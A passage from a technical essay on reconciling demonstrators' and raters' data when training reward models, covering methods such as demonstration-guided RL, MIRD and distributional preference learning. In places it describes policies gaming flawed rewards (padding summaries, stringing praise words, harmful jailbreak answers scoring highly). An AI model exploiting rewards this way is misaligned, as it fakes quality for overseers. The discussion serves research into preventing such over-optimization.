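SPIN uses the same kind of pair but has no separate reward model.

Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraChat for two rounds. Its average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded from 1 to 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. They also tested the reward model on RewardBench.

| RewardBench category | Before reward learning | After two rounds |
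|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 79.6% |
| Difficult chat | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 69.8% |

The demonstrations evidently contained a lot of information about which answers people or benchmark designers prefer. But the reward model did no better than chance on safety. UltraChat may have too few examples of when to refuse a request, and without comparisons the reward model had no other way to learn this.

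In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarize Reddit posts. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate against the model that supplied the demonstrations rose from 24% after supervised fine-tuning to 33%. The method used no comparisons directly, but the model that wrote the demonstrations had already been trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, so raters had influenced the text being imitated.

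Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, explain why a reward learned this way can go wrong. They train a classifier D to estimate the probability that an answer is a demonstration and not a sample from the model. The reward is log D − log(1 − D). For a perfect classifier that sees both kinds equally often, it equals

r(x, y) = log(π_data(y | x) / π(y | x))

where π_data is the distribution of the demonstrations and π is the model's. The reward is high for answers that are more typical of the demonstrators than of the model, whether or not they are better.

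Suppose that 80% of the demonstrations and 60% of the model's answers are correct, while 2% of the demonstrations and 40% of the model's answers contain an em dash. If correctness and punctuation are independent, being correct raises the reward by 0.98 and avoiding the dash raises it by 3.49. A wrong answer without a dash then scores much higher than a correct answer with one. The same problem could affect the reward model of Zeng and colleagues, because its training pairs also contrast demonstrations with the model's own text.

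Sun and van der Schaar first fine-tune a copy of the model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. The classifier is therefore never trained on the demonstrations themselves. Its ideal reward is log(π_SFT/π_0), the implied reward measured against the model before fine-tuning. Quirks of the demonstrations can now affect the reward only if fine-tuning teaches them to the model, as it does with brevity.

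They tested this reward on prompts from HH-RLHF, with demonstrations by GPT-4. The fine-tuned model generated several answers to each prompt, and the reward selected one. GPT-4 then compared the selected answers with those chosen by a reward model trained on the human comparisons. On harmlessness, the demonstration-based reward won 42% of the time and lost 23%. On helpfulness, it won 32% and lost 38%. The rest were ties. Learning from demonstrations was therefore competitive, but GPT-4 was both the demonstrator and the judge and may have favored answers that resembled its own.

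Selecting the highest-scoring answer can also make the model favor one kind of answer more strongly than the demonstrators did. Suppose the original model writes the long beach summary half the time, and fine-tuning lowers that to the writers' 20%. The reward then favors the short version, so selecting the best of four samples from the fine-tuned model produces a short summary 99.8% of the time, compared with 80% for the writers.

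Without comparisons from raters, a developer also has no direct evidence about answers that demonstrators couldn't or didn't write. If demonstrators kept their answers short only to save effort, the learned reward will still favor short answers.

### Demonstrations as a target

A developer can keep the raters' reward model but stop the policy from pursuing the highest score. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, reward the policy for matching the demonstration's score:

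R_target(x, y) = −(R(x, y) − R(x, y_demo))²

Here R is the ordinary reward model, and the highest possible reward is zero. The raters still determine how the model scores each answer, and the demonstration sets the policy's target reward.

Suppose the reward model scores the beach poster's own summary at 2.0 and a padded version at 2.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the padded version by 0.6. Under the new objective, the padded version receives −0.36, so padding is no longer rewarded.

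But suppose a summary that adds the date and the bicycle scores 2.8. It receives −0.64, less than the padded version, although it is the most useful of the three. The objective penalizes every score above the demonstration's, whether the increase comes from padding or from a real improvement.

The harm is greater when the demonstration is poor. If another writer's summary leaves out the question he wanted answered, it might score 0.5. A good summary that scored 2.8 would then receive −5.29, while one that also left out the question and scored 0.7 would receive −0.04.

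Averaging limits the damage somewhat. The policy is given the prompt but not the demonstration, so it does best by matching the average score that demonstrations receive on similar prompts. One careless writer among many good ones lowers that average only slightly. But if most writers are careless, or if the policy already writes better than they do, matching the average will hold it back.

A gentler version would use min(R(x, y), R(x, y_demo)) as the reward. Answers that score above the demonstration would all receive the same reward, so only the KL penalty would distinguish them. This would remove the policy's incentive to pad, but also its incentive to improve on the demonstration.

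Two texts can also get the same score without being similar, because padding can make up for missing content. Rita and colleagues found something like this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts.

| Summaries | Reward-model score | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 | 44 |
| Maximizing the score | 5.64 | 95 |
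| Matching the score | 4.17 | 138 |
| Maximizing the score with a tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 |
| Matching the score and the length | 4.23 | 39 |

The policy that matched only the score reached the demonstrations' score with summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrations. When Rita and colleagues added a separate target for length, the policy matched both. They standardized the two objectives before adding them, so they didn't have to search for a length penalty. Their method provides a working per-prompt length target, which earlier corrections for length bias lacked.

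The summarization experiment shows little about conflict, because its "demonstrations" were summaries that raters had confidently chosen over an alternative. It also shows little harm from maximizing the reward. A language model judged 94% of the demonstrations successful, and at least 99% of the policy's summaries, whether the policy maximized the score or matched the target score. Such a coarse yes-or-no test would miss many improvements that the target might have blocked.

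The benefit is clearer in an experiment on positive movie reviews, where people had written the demonstrations. A policy that maximized a sentiment classifier's score produced strings of words such as "beautifully" and "brilliantly". The judge considered 9% of its reviews natural, compared with 73% of the human reviews and 68% of those from a policy that matched the human reviews' scores. A well-chosen KL penalty did about as well, but Rita and colleagues had to try several values to find it. The scores came from a classifier, not from raters, so matching them protected against a flawed reward but didn't settle any disagreement between people.

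### Demonstrations as a brake

Imitation can also restrain the policy where the raters' reward model is unreliable. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that a finite set of comparisons provides little information about some answers. A reward model may overrate such an answer by chance, and optimization will then steer the policy toward it.

In their theoretical method, an imagined opponent looks for a reward that fits the comparisons well but scores a given policy's answers as low as possible relative to those of a baseline policy. The developer then picks the policy that does best against this opponent. An answer whose high score rests on little evidence is a poor choice, because the opponent can lower the score without fitting the comparisons much worse.

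Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the set of possible rewards, this is equivalent to minimizing

L_DPO(π) − w · E[log π(y_b | x)]

where L_DPO is the DPO loss on the comparisons, y_b is an answer from the baseline policy, and w is the weight on imitation. The formula has the same form as Direct AIHF, but the reason for the imitation term is different. AIHF treats demonstrations as further evidence about the reward, while here imitation keeps the policy close to answers that the comparisons cover, and away from the unseen answers that DPO alone permits.

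The resulting method outperformed DPO by a small margin. GPT-4 chose its answers over DPO's 56% of the time for one 7-billion-parameter model and 54% for another. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points and neither result is clearly above 50%. On AlpacaEval, the method's length-adjusted win rate against a version of GPT-4 was 23.3% for the first model, compared with 21.2% for DPO. For the second model, the two methods scored almost the same.

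The theoretical guarantee bounds how far the policy's average true reward can fall below that of any policy the comparisons cover well. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. It assumes that the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the set of rewards under consideration includes the raters' true reward.

The theorem can still hold when writers and raters disagree, but the true reward in it is the raters' reward. If raters consistently favor flattery, the theorem guarantees that the policy will come close to satisfying that preference. The imitation term protects against mistakes in estimating what raters want, but not against raters wanting the wrong thing.

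The recommended weight on imitation, w, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparisons, so the demonstrators' influence is meant to vanish as the developer learns more about the raters. Suppose a developer imitates the beach writers, who choose the long summary 20% of the time, and applies DPO to comparisons from raters who prefer it 70% of the time. The starting policy writes each version equally often, and DPO's β is fixed at 0.1. With w = 0.1, the trained policy writes the long version 41% of the time. With ten times as many comparisons, w falls to 0.01 and the long version's share rises to 99%.

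The guarantee also requires the comparisons to cover the text that the policy imitates. If raters compare only model answers, their choices can't rule out a large bonus for human-sounding text, so the bound becomes infinite. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by imitating the preferred answers in the comparisons, so their experiments had no separate demonstrators. A developer who wants to imitate contractors' answers should include some of them in the comparisons.

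### Dividing the attributes

None of these methods lets writers decide some things and raters others. A developer might trust demonstrators on length and tone, because they can follow a style guide, and trust raters to say which answer is correct and useful. This would follow Coyne's advice to separate the dimensions. One way to do it is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_0)

subject to

E[d_k(x, y)] ≤ ε_k for each attribute k that the demonstrators control

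Here r is a reward model trained on judgments of correctness and usefulness. Each d_k measures how far the answer departs from the demonstration in one attribute. For length, d_k could be the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths. The tolerance ε_k is the largest average departure the developer allows.

To train the policy, the developer gives each constraint a multiplier μ_k and optimizes r − Σ μ_k · d_k, with the usual KL penalty. After each round, the multiplier changes according to

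μ_k ← max(0, μ_k + s · (average d_k − ε_k))

where s is a small step size. If the answers depart too far from the demonstrations, the multiplier rises and the penalty grows. Once they are within the tolerance, it falls, and it reaches zero if the constraint is no longer needed.

A fixed weight can't adapt in this way. Suppose the developer caps long beach summaries at 20%, the share the writers wrote. The initial policy writes both versions equally often, and λ is 0.1. If the reward model scores the long version 0.85 higher, as the raters' choices imply, a penalty of 0.99 on long summaries meets the limit. The table shows what happens if the difference in scores is not 0.85.

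| Reward advantage of the long version | Long summaries with a fixed penalty of 0.99 | Long summaries with the constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | almost 0% | 5% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.7% | 20% | 0.64 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 20% | 0.99 |
| 1.70 | 99.9% | 20% | 1.84 |

If the penalty is fixed, a stronger preference for length in the reward model overrides the writers' standard, and a weaker one produces fewer long summaries than the developer was willing to allow. The constraint instead fixes the limit and adjusts the penalty.

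The multiplier also measures the conflict. At the optimum, it equals the rate at which the objective improves as the limit is relaxed slightly. It is zero when the raters' reward doesn't conflict with the demonstrators' standard, and large when meeting that standard sacrifices a lot of the raters' reward. Joint training can converge without producing a comparable number for the developer to inspect.

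The division works only if the attributes are reasonably separate. If a correct explanation needs 120 tokens and the demonstrator stopped at 30, a strict length limit will make the answer less complete. An average limit lets the policy use more words where they help most if it uses fewer elsewhere. Raters can also treat length as a sign of usefulness, so that their preferences still reward longer answers. A policy that can't write more may then drop its hedges to save space, as in the experiments on bias substitution.

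Giving raters control over correctness makes sense only if they can check it. In the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers sometimes preferred a persuasive but false answer. Specialist demonstrators would be the better source in such cases, so the developer could reverse the division for technical questions and give demonstrators control over correctness.

Rita and colleagues tested part of this idea by matching the demonstrations' length and reward score separately. But they also held the raters' score to the demonstrations' level, whereas the constrained objective would let it rise. Moskovitz and colleagues had earlier adjusted the weights on several rewards during training so that none exceeded the point where further optimization lowers quality. They set those limits using a trusted measure of quality, not demonstrations. A full test would need independent demonstrators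 whose answers differ from the raters' choices in length or tone, and judges who score correctness and style separately.

### The designer's choice

Any priority rule imposes the designers' views. Someone at the company decides that writers control length, and neither the raters nor the users agreed to it. Pooling the data doesn't avoid this problem, because the developer then sets the weights through the data it buys. Coyne likewise points out that combining several values in a single reward weights them implicitly.

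The reply shows that pooling isn't neutral, but not that any particular priority rule is right. A wrong explicit rule can do more harm than pooling, because pooling usually leaves each group some influence, while a strict limit on length stays in force however many raters object. The advantage of an explicit rule is that other people can see it and dispute it.

They can do so only if the developer describes it honestly. Coyne warns that a company might present its annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control through instructions and selection. The annotators would then seem partly responsible for harmful answers. If a company wants its own style, it can say so and accept responsibility for the result.

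The designers also don't have to set every limit themselves. Coyne suggests asking, as for any other judgment, whether designers, informed annotators or people with authority should settle conflicts between values. A developer could, for example, train models with several length tolerances, show a representative panel the models' answers and how much each tolerance reduces usefulness, and let the panel choose.

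## Keeping the disagreement in the learned reward

When a developer has no good reason to trust either the writers or the raters more, the developer can learn a range of possible rewards instead of choosing one group. A system that uses this range can act normally where the groups agree and more carefully where they don't.

### Why a pooled estimate looks confident

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a woman, Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from her words will infer that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices will infer cake. She may say she wants toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but keep giving in to temptation. At least one method rests on a wrong assumption, but an observer can't tell which.

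The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is Bayes' rule, which multiplies their likelihoods:

P(R | both data sets) ∝ P(R) · P(demonstrations | R) · P(comparisons | R)

This works if one reward produced both data sets in the assumed way. If it didn't, every candidate reward fits at least one data set badly, and the product is tiny everywhere. Normalization then scales the products up to sum to one, which removes any sign of the poor fit.

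With 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons, the joint fit to the beach example gives 45% long summaries. Because the fit assumes a single reward, its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which puts the writers' 20% and the raters' 70% each about seven standard errors from the estimate. The data are about 300 billion times less probable under the shared reward than under separate ones, but the normalized result doesn't show this. It gives a 92% probability that the short summary is better. With 1,000 observations from each group and the same shares, that probability would exceed 99.999%.

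Researchers still combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods. In *MAVRL*, for example, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) learn one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and the moments at which a supervisor stops an agent. They corrupted one kind of feedback at a time and gave the method no information about the corruption. In two grid worlds, the agent kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupt. It kept only 38% and 50% when the demonstration was corrupt, although each world had just one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. This is possibly because a demonstration's likelihood has a factor for every step, as a written answer's has for every token, so one careless demonstration counts as a long series of deliberate choices. The experiment simulated all feedback from one true reward,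 so it tested the effect of wrong noise levels, not of conflicting rewards.

### Mixing behavior

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a different method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). It builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a written reward as evidence of what the person who wrote it wants, rather than as the definition of it. In that paper's example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths, and the robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. The training environment had no lava, so a reward that also penalized lava would have produced the same behavior there. The robot should therefore consider both rewards possible and go around the lava.

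MIRD starts with two rewards, one learned from each source, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a share b between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate many episodes of behavior, each driven by one reward with probability b and by the other with probability 1 − b.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find the single reward that best explains the whole set, as if one agent had produced it.
4. Keep that reward as one sample.

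After many rounds, the samples form a distribution over rewards. For the beach summaries, let b be the share of behavior simulated from the raters' reward. Long summaries then make up a share

p = 0.2 + 0.5 · b

of the simulated set, and the inferred reward leads a model to write them at that rate. If every b is equally likely, p is spread evenly between 20% and 70%. The mean is 45%, as in the joint fit, but the standard deviation is 14 percentage points instead of 3.5. About 60% of the sampled rewards favor the short summary and 40% the long one. More data from the two groups would locate the ends of the range more precisely without bringing them closer together.

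The method has a worst-case guarantee. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of cakes in a kitchen. They prove that the behavior under any sampled reward has average features that lie between those of the two original behaviors. If the original behaviors are truly worth u_1 and u_2, the new one is worth

α · u_1 + (1 − α) · u_2

for some α between 0 and 1. This is never less than the smaller of u_1 and u_2, so an agent that follows a sampled reward does no worse than one that follows the worse of the two inputs. By the same formula, it also does no better than one that follows the better input.

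Adding the two rewards offers no such protection. In a small example from the paper, each reward alone leads the agent to a state with a certain feature, but their sum leads it to a third state without it. If the feature matters enough, the agent does worse with the sum than with either reward alone.

The guarantee applies only in the environment where the simulation took place. It is also of little use if both inputs are bad, for instance because writers and raters overlook the same fabricated claims.

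### Caution and usefulness

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four desiderata for how wide the range of rewards should be, listed in the table. They also propose a variant, MIRD-IF (for "independent features"), which simulates behavior from the two input rewards and every other reward that can be made by taking each feature's weight from one input or the other. They do this because each input may be right about some features and wrong about others.

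| Desideratum | Sum of the two rewards | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other | No | No | Yes |
| Include intermediate trade-offs between features | No | No | Yes |
| Keep behavior on which the inputs agree | Only if they agree on all behavior | Yes, feature by feature | Only if all the recombined rewards agree too |
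| Give both inputs' behavior similar weight | No | Yes | Yes |

They illustrate intermediate trade-offs with an assistant that books a flight for Alice. The options cost $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour and selects the $9 flight. But she has usually bought cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour and selects the $1 flight. The $2 flight is best if the weights are equal, and the $6 flight is best if an hour matters twice as much as a dollar. Any of the four could be right, so the assistant should ask her.

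MIRD's samples almost never favor a compromise between the cheapest and shortest flights, even if Alice would like one. MIRD mixes choices of those two flights, and each has a total of 10 when its dollars and hours are added. The other two flights total 7 and 8, so a reward that often selected them couldn't reproduce the averages in the simulated data. Similarly, a mixture of very short and very long summaries gives no support to one of medium length. MIRD-IF also simulates a traveler who weights dollars and hours equally and would usually choose the $2 flight.

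The experiments took place in a small grid-world kitchen. An agent can turn flour into dough and then into cake or avocado toast, or turn the flour directly into pasta, and it can't undo any of these steps. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) − λ · E[max(Q_r(wait) − Q_r(a), 0)]

where Q(a) is the future reward it expects after a, and the average runs over the sampled rewards r. The second term is a penalty for closing off options that some sampled reward values.

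| Input rewards | Sum of the two rewards | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strongly favors cake, the other toast, and both mildly favor pasta | Makes cake or toast | Makes dough | Keeps the flour |
| Both favor cake | Makes cake | Makes cake | Makes cake |
| One favors toast, the other favors cake less strongly | Always makes toast | Seldom commits to toast | Commits to toast more often than MIRD |

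The top row shows the trade-off between caution and usefulness. If the person wants cake or toast, making dough is useful progress and keeping the flour is needless delay. If the person wants pasta, MIRD has only used up the flour. In the third setting, the ideal action is to make dough and stop, but both versions of MIRD sometimes did nothing. Inverse reinforcement learning had occasionally given dough a negative reward that neither input justified.

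### What a system can do with the spread

The spread is useful only if a system can do something other than answer immediately, because a system that must answer immediately and maximizes expected reward uses only the average. For the beach post, the average reward advantage of the long summary is −0.22 under MIRD and about −0.20 under the joint fit, so the system would give the short summary either way. Drawing a new reward from the range for each user wouldn't help, because the system would write the long summary 45% of the time, as the joint policy does.

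If the system can ask the user, the two methods lead to different decisions. Asking helps when the user turns out to want the long version. The expected gain from knowing the answer is 0.16 units of reward averaged over MIRD's range, but only 0.005 under the joint fit, because that fit leaves little doubt about which version the user wants. If being asked is as bad for the user as losing 0.05 units of reward, only the system using MIRD's wider range will ask.

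A system can also avoid a commitment without asking, as the cook does by making dough. It could give the short summary and offer to add the date and the bicycle, or save a draft instead of posting it. Before deployment, the developer could list the prompts with the widest spread and refer them to someone with the knowledge or authority to decide them.

### Differences among raters

MIRD needs two separate rewards to start with. But disagreement can also be buried inside a single collection of comparisons, if the records don't show who judged a pair or by what standard. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. Their method gives each answer a distribution of rewards instead of one score. In one version, a network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and

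P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward levels, so its distributions can have two peaks.

The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models weren't given labels distinguishing the two. The researchers measured how much of the variation in reward came from differences between the answers rather than from hidden context. For the first version, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop shows that the combined data mix different standards.

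The spread also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A harmful answer can be very helpful, so it may get a high average reward with a wide spread. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The version with fixed reward levels did so for 32.1% when answers were compared by the average of each distribution, but for only 13.4% when they were compared by the first percentile. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers tested only the scoring of prepared answers and didn't train a policy on the rewards.

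Later work uses spread in similar ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards where annotators disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its reward distributions more often have several peaks when human ratings are polarized.

A wide distribution doesn't explain itself, however. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate lasting differences between people from inconsistency or indifference. A 70% preference for the long summary could arise in at least three ways:

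- Every rater picks the long one 70% of the time.
- 70% of raters always prefer the long one and 30% always prefer the short one.
- 40% prefer the long one, and 60% see no difference and flip a coin.

Showing a rater the same pair twice helps to separate these cases, and can also reveal inattentive raters. Two different raters will disagree 42% of the time in all three cases. A single rater will contradict himself 42% of the time in the first case, never in the second and 30% of the time in the third. Letting raters answer "no preference" reveals the indifferent ones directly. Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out inconsistency, personalizing where differences last, and asking or abstaining where many raters have no preference. They tested the theory only on synthetic data.

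Comparisons also don't determine the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation in the formula above leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. They add two judgments of each answer on its own, whether it passes a low threshold and whether it passes a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, for example, and an answer passes them with probabilities of 80% and 30%, then the thresholds lie 0.84 standard deviations below the mean and 0.52 above it. The standard deviation is therefore 1/(0.84 + 0.52), or 0.73, and the mean is 0.62.

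Fang and colleagues built their reward model on a language model and report that it outperformed other methods on four data sets with diverging preferences. Existing data sets rarely contain threshold judgments, so the researchers generated them with other reward models and AI judges. Biases in those models and judges could affect the estimated spread.

### When the groups are known

*MiCRo* (2025) has to infer hidden subgroups from pooled comparisons, and it gives each subgroup its own Bradley–Terry reward. A developer with demonstrations and comparisons already knows which group each observation came from, so they can fit one reward to the demonstrations and another to the comparisons.

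Combining the two groups into one distribution per answer would waste this knowledge. The formula of Siththaranjan and colleagues treats the rewards of two answers as independent, but the group that likes the long summary more also likes the short one less. The developer can preserve this link by drawing a group at random and scoring every answer with that group's reward.

Caution is hard to define for two known groups because the cautious choice can depend on where their rewards are set to zero. A natural rule is to take the lower of the two groups' rewards for each answer, then choose the answer where that lower reward is highest. But an implied reward fixes only the differences between answers, so someone has to choose a zero. If the short summary has reward 0 for both groups, the long one has −1.39 for the writers and 0.85 for the raters. Its lower reward is −1.39, so the rule picks the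 short summary. If the long summary has reward 0 instead, the short one has 1.39 and −0.85, so the rule picks the long summary, even though neither group's preferences have changed. Threshold judgments could supply a common zero if both groups made them about the same answers.

The weights also need justification. If 30% of raters dissent, that figure estimates the level of dissent in a population, provided the raters are a fair sample of it. There is no comparable fact to determine how much weight writers should get relative to raters. In MIRD the developer sets this balance through the distribution of b, and the equal weighting in the examples above is a convention.

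### Pooling as a vote

Combining two groups' preferences is a problem in social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. One classic answer is the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues summarize it, maximizing a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities, provided those utilities are correct, leads to outcomes where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

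The two-stage pipeline resembles such a sum because it adds the writers' and raters' implied rewards, but adding them requires a common scale. The writers' implied advantage for the long summary is −1.39β, where β is their unknown temperature, and the raters' is 0.85. The total favors the short summary if β is above 0.61 and the long one if it is below. The choice data can't determine how many units of the raters' reward equal one unit of the writers'.

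*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) notes that, in a weighted sum, many slightly higher rewards can also hide one that is dangerously low. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) combines language model policies instead of rewards, partly because sums are sensitive to scale. MIRD similarly avoids the scale problem by mixing behavior.

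Pooled comparisons follow a different voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair of answers appears equally often, an ordinary reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each one wins. The winner can depend on an answer that no rater ranks first. If 60% of raters rank three summaries short, long, padded, and the other 40% rank them long, padded, short, the long summary wins with an average of 70%, against 60% for the short one. Without the padded summary, the short one would win.

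| Summary | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long summary ranks first, although 60% of raters prefer the short one to it. Without the padded summary in the data, the short one would rank first. A developer can change the outcome just by choosing which answers to compare.

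Raters can also change it by misreporting their preferences. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer the padded summary to the long one, the long summary's average would fall to 40% and the short one would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to misreport, such as random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. For writers and raters, this would mean choosing one group by coin toss and following only its preferences.

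Borda count also gives too little weight to strong preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students with college admissions. Most of its users are wealthy and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. The pooled reward favors leaving it out.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad this can get. They assume each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers a to b with probability σ(k · (u(a) − u(b))), where a larger k means more reliable choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

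To see how distortion arises, put numbers on the Pell Grant case. For 20% of users the information is worth 1 and leaving it out is worth 0. For the other 80% it is worth 0 and leaving it out is worth 0.1. At k = 10, the information wins

0.2 × σ(10) + 0.8 × σ(−1) = 42%

of comparisons, so a model trained without a KL limit leaves it out. Average utility is then 0.08, when it could have been 0.20, a distortion of 2.5.

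Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user provides only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about k/2 in some case. For standard training on pooled comparisons, the worst case is at least about k, and with a limit on KL divergence it can grow exponentially in k. Nash learning from human feedback, whose target is a policy that no permitted alternative beats in a majority of comparisons, has a worst case of about k/2 with or without that limit. These worst-case results don't show how much utility is lost with a typical data set. In the Pell Grant example, Nash learning would also leave the information out, because it uses only the winner of each comparison.

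### Parties or instruments

Social choice assumes that each voter has a claim to influence the result. Writers and raters probably have no such claim, since they are contractors who write and judge answers for other people to read. In Coyne's evidence role, they resemble two instruments that measure the same quantity. If two thermometers read 20 and 70 degrees, fairness is no reason to average them. At least one is wrong, and the average of 45 may be wrong too, so it makes sense to find out which thermometer is faulty.

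On this view, a wide range of rewards is temporary, and better evidence should narrow it. If the groups are instead parties with their own interests, better evidence may not reduce their disagreement. The weights should then depend on how many people the result affects and how much it matters to them, and a lasting compromise can be fair.

Some demonstrators and raters do have a claim of their own. The author of the beach post has more right than a hired labeler to decide how strangers see his question. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up are judging a product they use themselves. But their claim covers only their own conversations, so a user who enjoys flattery may be entitled to a warmer tone, but not to have the model flatter everyone else.

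The instrument view therefore seems the better default for most contractor data, with the users as the parties. It also gives a clear reason to ask the user when the spread is wide, because the user's answer can settle which summary is best for them. That answer couldn't settle a dispute between two groups that both had a right to decide.

### From grid worlds to text

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested MIRD only in the small kitchen, with linear rewards and a known list of states. They didn't test it on human data or combine it with a method for asking questions. They expected it to need a great deal of computation at larger scale, because each sampled reward requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning.

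Language models offer a shortcut. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that a policy learned by imitation could replace one of the input rewards, and a model fine-tuned on demonstrations is such a policy. Let π_D be that model and π_P one trained on the raters' preferences. If a reward can depend on the whole answer without restriction, the one that explains a mixture of their outputs is

r_b(x, y) = β · log((b · π_P(y | x) + (1 − b) · π_D(y | x)) / π_0(y | x))

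A developer could calculate this for any b from the probabilities that three existing models assign to the answer, without any further training.

But for long answers, most of the range would understate how unlikely the writers were to produce an answer that the raters favor. If each token of a 100-token answer is 10% more probable under π_P than under π_D, the whole answer is about 14,000 times as probable. At β = 1, the writers' implied reward for it is then 9.5 below the raters'. The mixed reward is only 2.3 below the raters' even when b is 0.1, because a mixture readily produces anything that either group favors. The developer could keep the two original rewards alongside the mixtures, or apply MIRD to a few measured features, such as length and agreement, where the shares stay comparable.
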